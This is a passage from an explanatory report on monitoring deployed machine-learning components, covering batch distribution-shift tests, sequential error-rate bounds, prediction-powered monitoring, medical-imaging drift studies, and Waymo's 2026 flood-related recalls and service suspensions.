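| Share of crashes the guard prevented | 75% | 60% |
| Crashes per km with the guard | 0.17 | 0.20 |

The fifth version was the better driver, but the guarded car crashed 18% more often with it. Further training had apparently taught the driver to avoid many of the situations that the guard could handle, so a larger share of the remaining situations was hard for both driver and guard. An engineer who reused the guard's success rate from the second version would have underestimated the fifth version's crash rate by 39%, averaged over all traffic levels.

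These cars crashed every few kilometres, far more often than any car on public roads. Terrosi and colleagues offer the result as proof that the effect can happen and do not claim that it is common. The guard still made every version safer, although the simulation excluded accidents caused by the guard braking needlessly. Safety engineers therefore have to test the driver and the guard together after every update, which removes much of the saving.

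One of the practitioners whom Heyn and colleagues interviewed made the same objection to moving safety "from the model to the monitor". In a longer report, *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) accept part of it. They acknowledge that a guard may itself need machine learning to perceive its surroundings, and that engineers cannot validate a claim that the guard and the component fail independently. They want engineers to design the layers as a whole. The remaining disagreement is mostly about how much work a guard saves, which depends on the task. Checking an aircraft's position against fixed limits needs no learned component, but checking whether a detector has overlooked a pedestrian usually does.

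Another weakness of monitors fitted to data is that developers often fit them to the same data as the model. In the runway experiment, both the OOD and the OMS monitor learned what was normal from the detector's own training images. Such monitors may still raise an alarm when a condition is entirely missing from the training data, as they would for night images if every training image were bright. Wrong labels are harder to catch. If annotators skipped half-hidden people, an OMS monitor fitted to the detector's "correct" outputs learns that ignoring such people is normal. Monitors that check each detected object may also have nothing to check when the detector misses an object.

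*Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction* (2026) describes a monitor that relies less on the detector. It compares the detector's features with those of a separate, general-purpose vision model, and is meant to catch missed objects even when the detector's internal values look normal. The second model learned from other data, so it may recognise a half-hidden person whom the detector misses. But developers still have to set the alarm threshold and measure the monitor's performance. If they use the same faulty labels for this, every correct alarm about such a person will count as false. To avoid this, they would need new annotators to relabel at least the test images.

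## From 2022: Tracking performance after release

The monitors in the runway experiment check one image at a time, so they can miss a change that shows only across many images. Suppose a fleet's share of night driving rises from 10% to 40%. Each night image resembles the night images in the training data, so a monitor is unlikely to reject it. But in the earlier weighting example, the same change more than doubled the detector's error rate. Operators therefore have to check whether the stream of runtime data, or the component's performance on it, has changed since release.

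### Comparing batches

A two-sample test estimates how often chance alone would produce a difference as large as the one between two batches if both came from the same distribution. Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018), in *Failing Loudly*, compared ways of applying such tests to images without labels. An image has too many pixels for most tests to work well, so the researchers first reduced each one to a few numbers. The best method overall used the outputs of the classifier that was already in place:

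1. Run a batch of held-back images and a batch of runtime images through the classifier, and record the probability it gives to each class.
2. For each class, find the share of images in each batch whose probability is below some value z. Repeat this for every z and note the largest gap between the two shares, which statisticians call the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic.
3. Convert each gap into a p-value, the probability of a gap at least that large if nothing has changed.
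4. Raise an alarm if the smallest p-value is below 0.05 divided by the number of classes. The division is needed because every class adds another chance of a false alarm.

With ten classes and 100 images in each batch, the gap has to reach about 0.25. With 1,000 images in each, 0.08 is enough.

Rabanser and colleagues altered datasets of handwritten digits and small photographs in ten ways, such as by adding noise, rotating images or removing some images of one class. The table gives the share of tests that detected the change.

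| Runtime images | All changes | Small changes | Large changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 47% | 14% | 82% |
| 1,000 | 70% | 40% | 96% |
| 10,000 | 79% | 54% | 100% |

When a change affected only 10% of the runtime images, the test caught it 54% of the time with 1,000 images. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that detectors for single unusual inputs may work better in that case.

### Changes that do no harm

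Some of the changes that the tests detected did not affect the classifier. In one experiment, the held-back and runtime photographs showed objects from opposite sides. The test correctly found a difference, but the classifier was just as accurate. The tests also found a harmless difference between the original training and test sets of MNIST, where the handwritten sixes in the training set lean slightly to the right.

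*Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?* (Badea, Rotaru and colleagues, 2026) showed more directly that a test can respond to irrelevant changes. The researchers changed the internal features of two public models that read chest X-rays, but only in directions that the last layer ignores, so every output stayed the same. A test on the features raised an alarm for all six changes, and a test on the outputs raised none. When the researchers instead altered the images in 30 ways, such as blurring and rotating them, the feature test raised an alarm in 97% of cases and the output test in 52%.

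Signals based on outputs best predicted how much the models' probabilities would worsen, but a signal based on features best predicted the loss of AUROC. Which signal operators should watch therefore depends on which kind of harm matters. Neither model met the study's own minimum accuracy on these X-rays, so the results show what the tests respond to but provide little evidence about clinical use.

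People can find out whether a change in the data is harmful by labelling a few runtime images. Rabanser and colleagues trained a second classifier to distinguish new images from earlier ones, then measured the original model's accuracy on the images that looked most typical of the new batch. They needed to label only one in every 100 to 1,000 images. This method probably overstates the average drop in accuracy because it picks the images that have changed most, but that is acceptable in a safety check.

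### False alarms from repeated tests

The 5% false-alarm rate of a batch test applies to a single test. If a hospital runs the test every week on new patients, and the results are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is

1 − 0.95^52 = 93%

and the hospital should expect two or three of them.

Dividing the 5% by 52 fixes this for one year but leaves nothing for the next. A hospital that wants to keep testing indefinitely can give each week a smaller share of the 5% than the week before, in proportion to 1/i² for week i. The first week then gets 3%, but by week 52 the share is about 0.001%. The hospital would then ignore any difference that chance could produce more than once in 89,000 tests, so a real problem could go unnoticed for a long time.

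Retesting on all the data so far whenever new data arrive causes a similar problem. In *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021) simulated this with an ordinary confidence bound that should be wrong 10% of the time. When they recalculated it continually, the chance that it had been wrong at some point soon passed 10%. Corrections like the one above prevented this, but made the bound much looser than necessary.

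### Tracking the error rate

Podkopaev and Ramdas presented an alternative at a conference in 2022 that deals with both harmless changes and repeated tests. It needs true labels for at least some runtime data but makes almost no assumptions about how the data change.

1. Choose a loss with a fixed range, such as the simple 0-or-1 loss, and a tolerance ε, the increase in average loss that is acceptable.
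2. Before release, use held-back examples to calculate U, an upper bound on the component's expected loss.
3. After release, update L_t, a lower bound on the average loss over the first t runtime examples, whenever labels arrive.
4. Raise an alarm if L_t is greater than U + ε.

A change that leaves the loss within the tolerance should not trigger an alarm, however obvious it is in the data. If developers allow each bound a 2.5% chance of being wrong, the chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most 5%, even if the monitor runs for years.

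This guarantee requires L_t to be valid at every time t at once. One way to build such a bound is to imagine a gambler who bets that the error rate is higher than some value m. The gambler starts with £1 and, after each labelled example, multiplies the money by

1 + λ × (z − m)

where z is 1 if the component was wrong and 0 if it was right, and λ is the size of the bet. If the true error rate is m, the game is fair, and nobody has more than a 1 in 40 chance of ever turning £1 into £40 in a fair game without borrowing. If the gambler does reach £40, the monitor can therefore rule out m as too low. L_t is the highest error rate that it has ruled out so far.

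For example, suppose a component is wrong on 100 of 1,000 held-back images. U is about 12%, so with a tolerance of five percentage points the alarm limit is 17%. A true error rate of 16% should never cause an alarm, although it is six points above the measured 10%, because U includes a margin for chance. If the true rate is 30% from the day of release, a gambler with well-chosen bets will typically rule out 17% after about 70 labelled images. If the true rate is 20%, this takes about 1,200 images. Shekhar and Ramdas (2023), in *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences*, likewise show that a related method detects larger rises in loss sooner.

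Podkopaev and Ramdas tried the method on a network that recognizes handwritten digits, with a tolerance of ten points. Of the distortions they tested, only moving the digit within the image was consistently harmful, though it looks the least serious to a person. In a test with small photographs, only the heaviest of three levels of fog was consistently harmful.

Because L_t concerns the average loss since release, a long good record can hide a recent failure. If the component makes errors on 10% of its first 10,000 images and 30% after that, the average passes 17% only after about 5,400 more images. The drift detector from 2004 was slow for the same reason. Operators can instead start a new test at every step and respond when any test raises an alarm. But this guarantees only that false alarms come at least 1/δ steps apart on average, where δ is the false-alarm probability of each test. With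 δ at 5%, there could be a false alarm every 20 images on average. Raising the guaranteed average gap to 10,000 images requires a δ of 0.01%. The gambler then needs £20,000 instead of £40, which takes nearly three times as many labels.

### A few true labels and many predicted ones

Labels are often too expensive for this. A hospital might be able to pay a radiologist to check one scan in 16, for instance, while another model could label the rest for almost nothing. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, combine the two kinds of label in one estimate:

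Estimated loss = (average loss on unlabelled data, judged by predicted labels) + (average loss on labelled data, judged by true labels) − (average loss on labelled data, judged by predicted labels)

Suppose the component is wrong on 20% of 1,500 unlabelled scans when judged by the predicted labels. On 100 scans with true labels, it is wrong on 26, but comparing its output with the predicted labels gives only 19 errors. Using the predicted labels therefore seems to undercount errors by about seven in every 100 scans, so the estimate is 20% + (26% − 19%) = 27%.

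The estimate is right on average even if the predicted labels are poor, because the true labels correct for their bias. Good predicted labels make the estimate more precise, so the lower bound rises sooner. The method uses past data to set how much weight the predicted labels get. At full weight, an estimate from one true label can range from −1 to 2 instead of from 0 to 1, and the bound has to allow for this. Predicted labels therefore help only if they are accurate enough to make up for the wider range.

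In their first experiment, Zhang and colleagues gradually added noise to small photographs. At each step, they gave the monitor one true label and 15 labels predicted by a larger network. In the second experiment, they monitored a small language model as its questions got harder.

| | Loss passes the limit | Alarm with both kinds of label | Alarm with true labels only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | Step 600 | Step 760 | Step 800 |
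| Questions | Step 280 | Step 500 | Step 530 |

The predicted labels shortened the delay by 20% for the photographs and 12% for the questions. A monitor that used no true labels never raised an alarm about the photographs during the experiment. The delay also depended on the quality of the predicted labels. On the questions, the average alarm came at step 509 with the weakest labelling model and at step 450 with GPT-4.1, the strongest of the five models compared.

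These gains are useful but modest, and the experiments allowed a 25% chance of a false alarm. With the more usual 5%, all the alarms would come later.

Zhang and colleagues' guarantee, which they describe as free of assumptions, makes none about the labelling model or how the data change over time. It does require the labelled examples at each step to be a random sample from the same distribution as the unlabelled ones. Hospital labels seldom meet this requirement. If doctors order biopsies mainly for scans that the model has flagged, the tumours it misses rarely get a true label, and the correction cannot account for them.

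### X-rays during the pandemic

Tracking performance can also miss a change in the patients. In *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data*, Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues (2024) studied 239,235 chest X-rays taken at a Canadian hospital group between 2016 and 2020, using a model that looks for 14 findings, such as pneumonia. When COVID-19 arrived in March 2020, many X-rays showed a pattern that had been uncommon before, and fewer patients came in with other diseases. Radiologists could see both changes. The model's average AUROC hardly changed, but a two-sample test on the images and the model's outputs detected the start and end of the first wave, with a delay.

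This does not establish that the model had become dangerous. It may have recognised its 14 findings as well as before, in which case the alarm was about another harmless change. But Kore and colleagues give good reasons not to rely on a steady score:

- COVID-19 was not one of the 14 findings, so the score could not show whether the model handled it properly. A model that calls a new disease "normal" can keep a perfect score on the old ones.
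- A program had extracted the labels from radiologists' reports. If the reports change along with the patients, the program may make new mistakes that hide the model's.
- Hospitals often check a fixed sample. Suppose a model is wrong on 7% of men and 20% of women, and staff check 90 men and 10 women each month. They will find about 8% errors. If the hospital's patients change from 90% men to 90% women, the true error rate rises to almost 19%, but the monthly check will still find about 8%.

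An average over many findings also hides changes in individual ones. When the researchers changed which hospital most patients came from, average scores changed by less than 3%, but scores for individual findings changed more. Tracking each finding separately is noisy and brings back the problem of running many tests.

The two-sample tests also had weaknesses. With 4,000 images in each batch, the combined test detected a 5% increase in patients aged 18 to 35, but it detected an increase in patients over 65 only when it reached 30%. With 500 images in each batch, it did not detect even a large increase in the share of men. A small hospital might take months to collect 4,000 X-rays. The researchers also did not correct for repeated testing, so some alarms over five years would be due to chance.

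Kore and colleagues recommend using both methods, which makes sense because their weaknesses differ. A two-sample test is cheap and needs no labels, so a hospital can use it to decide when to pay for new ones. The hospital can then use the new labels to check whether a detected change did any harm.

### Late labels and treated patients

Podkopaev and Ramdas's method can use labels that arrive late, but its alarm will then be late too. If biopsy results take three months, a scanner fault that starts today can affect three months of patients before the monitor receives any evidence of it. Early labels can also mislead, because urgent cases tend to get their results first. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (Naveed, Barnett and colleagues, 2025), a review of 136 publications, explains that engineers often use changes in the data as a stand-in for performance because true labels are unavailable.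 Such changes are a reasonable warning sign, but the chest X-ray experiments show that they are a poor measure of harm.

Labels can disappear when a model replaces the person who supplied them. *Autonomous reporting of 'normal' chest X-rays by artificial intelligence*, a discussion of British practice, considers letting a model report healthy X-rays without a radiologist. Hospitals could then no longer compare the model's reports with a radiologist's, so the paper suggests that radiologists re-read a random selection. If they re-read 1,000 out of 100,000 and found no mistakes, by the rule of three the miss rate could still be as high as 0.3%, or about 300 missed abnormalities in the whole set. A random selection would at least satisfy the main assumption of prediction-powered monitoring.

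Treatment creates a harder problem, because acting on a good prediction can prevent the predicted outcome. Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients would deteriorate without extra treatment. A model flags 200 patients, including 80 of those 100, and doctors treat everyone it flags. The treatment works half the time.

| | If nobody acts on alerts | If doctors treat flagged patients |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged patients who deteriorate | 80 of 200 | 40 of 200 |
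| Other patients who deteriorate | 20 of 800 | 20 of 800 |
| Share of alerts that look right | 40% | 20% |
| Share of deteriorating patients flagged | 80% | 67% |

The model has saved 40 patients from deteriorating, but it scores worse on both measures. A monitor could raise an alarm because the model is working. Retraining on these records would be worse still, because the new model would learn that patients with these warning signs often do well and might stop flagging them.

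*Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools* (Ansari, Baur and Admon, 2026) proposes correcting for this with causal inference, which estimates what would have happened without the treatment. These estimates generally require records of whatever led doctors to treat some patients and not others, but a doctor's impression that someone looks unwell may not be recorded. Withholding alerts for a random group of patients would avoid this requirement, but would be hard to justify if the alerts help. Doctors' actions had the opposite effect in the Epic sepsis audits, making the model look better than it was.

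### Monitoring in US hospitals

The US Food and Drug Administration, which regulates medical devices, and European authorities stress that monitoring is important but do not specify how to detect a fall in performance, according to *Strategies for Embedding Prediction Models in Clinical Decision‑Making Workflows*. American hospitals therefore have to choose their own measure, tolerance and batch size, often without the staff to do so.

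*A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration*, a review of hospital AI, cites a national sample in which only 58.1% of US hospitals monitored their AI after installing it in 2024. Most of those that did had no continuous check for drift. The review also describes a COVID-19 diagnostic model whose AUROC stayed around 70% for 19 weeks after release, varying between 66% and 74%. A hospital that measured it only in the best weeks would have somewhat overestimated its performance. Like the X-ray studies, this follow-up measured the model's accuracy rather than whether monitoring improved care.

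### Responding to an alarm

An alarm is useful only if someone has decided how to respond to it. *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare Administration and Clinical Informatics*, a 2026 review, recommends that hospitals review, recalibrate, retrain, restrict or withdraw a failing system, depending on the risk. The main choices for a safety-critical component compare as follows.

| Response | What operators do | Main difficulty |
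|---|---|---|
| Reject | Send doubtful inputs to a person or another system | The fallback must be able to cope with them |
| Restrict | Narrow the operational design domain | The system must detect when it is outside the new limits |
| Retrain | Fit the component to newer data | This takes time and labels, and the new version has no record |
| Withdraw | Take the system out of service | Users lose whatever benefit it provided |

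Operators usually start with the fastest response. They can restrict or withdraw a system within hours, while collecting data, retraining and testing can take months. Recalibration is quicker than retraining but works in fewer cases. Adjusting the model's probabilities may be enough if a disease becomes rarer but otherwise looks the same, but it cannot fix a detector that no longer detects pedestrians.

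The right response also depends on the cause. If a supplier has changed a camera's settings, restoring the old settings may be the best remedy. Retraining would fit the component to the faulty data, as with the miscalibrated distance sensor.

### Waymo's flooded roads

In spring 2026 Waymo restricted its robotaxi service as a temporary remedy for cars driving into floodwater. AccuWeather's *Waymo suspends robotaxi service in 6 cities after floodwater incidents* (2026) reports that on 20 April an empty Waymo car drove into floodwater in San Antonio, Texas, and the water swept it into a creek. Nobody was hurt.

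According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), on faster roads the car's software could detect a lane that might be too flooded to cross and slow down, but not stop. More photographs of floods might help the software estimate how deep the water is, but it also needs a rule for what to do when the depth is unclear.

Waymo tightened its weather limits and changed its maps the same day, and began a recall on 24 April, according to Fox Business' *Waymo recalls massive autonomous fleet after incident flags major safety issue* (2026). The recall covered 3,791 vehicles, and the final remedy was still under development (NHTSA, 2026). Waymo told the Los Angeles Times that it was providing over half a million trips a week (*Waymo recalls thousands of its driverless cars*, 2026). One incident on a flooded road would barely change an average over that many trips, so operators also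 have to investigate severe single events without waiting for a statistical alarm.

How well the new limits worked depended on the information behind them. On 20 May, Waymo's cars drove into floodwater in Atlanta. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Waymo Atlanta operations paused after robotaxis got stuck in flash floods* (2026) reports Waymo's statement that the flooding began before any flash-flood advisory went out, and that such alerts are only one of the inputs to its weather monitoring. One of the newspaper's journalists was in a car that got stuck three times on one journey. The last time, under a bridge, the car took the right lane, although other cars were getting through shallower water in the left. Waymo did not answer the newspaper's question about how its cars would respond to a flood not caused by weather, such as one from a burst water main. A limit based on forecasts would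 not cover that case, so the car itself would have to recognise the danger.

Waymo then temporarily suspended service in Atlanta, Nashville, San Antonio, Houston, Dallas and Austin. It also stopped using highways while it improved how its cars handle construction zones, according to Semafor's *Waymo suspends services in six US cities after flooding* (2026). These pauses greatly reduced availability, but they did not depend on the cars recognising deep water.

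Waymo had responded more slowly to its school-bus fault. According to its December 2025 filing with NHTSA, the recall stemmed from an event on 22 September that was found through field monitoring. The company began installing a fix about six weeks after that event and did not pause its service at school times in the meantime. Part of the reason may be that school buses run twice a day for most of the year, so pausing for them would disrupt the service more than pausing for a storm.

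Waymo still relied on suspensions in the autumn. On 18 November it suspended service in the San Francisco Bay Area because of heavy rain and local flooding, CBS News reported in *Bay Area Waymo robotaxi service suspended amid storm, flooding* (2026). At the end of the month, it recalled all 4,488 of its vehicles over two other faults, according to Rivers' *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (2026). Cars had entered closed freeway lanes and had failed to stay stopped when police officers signalled by hand.
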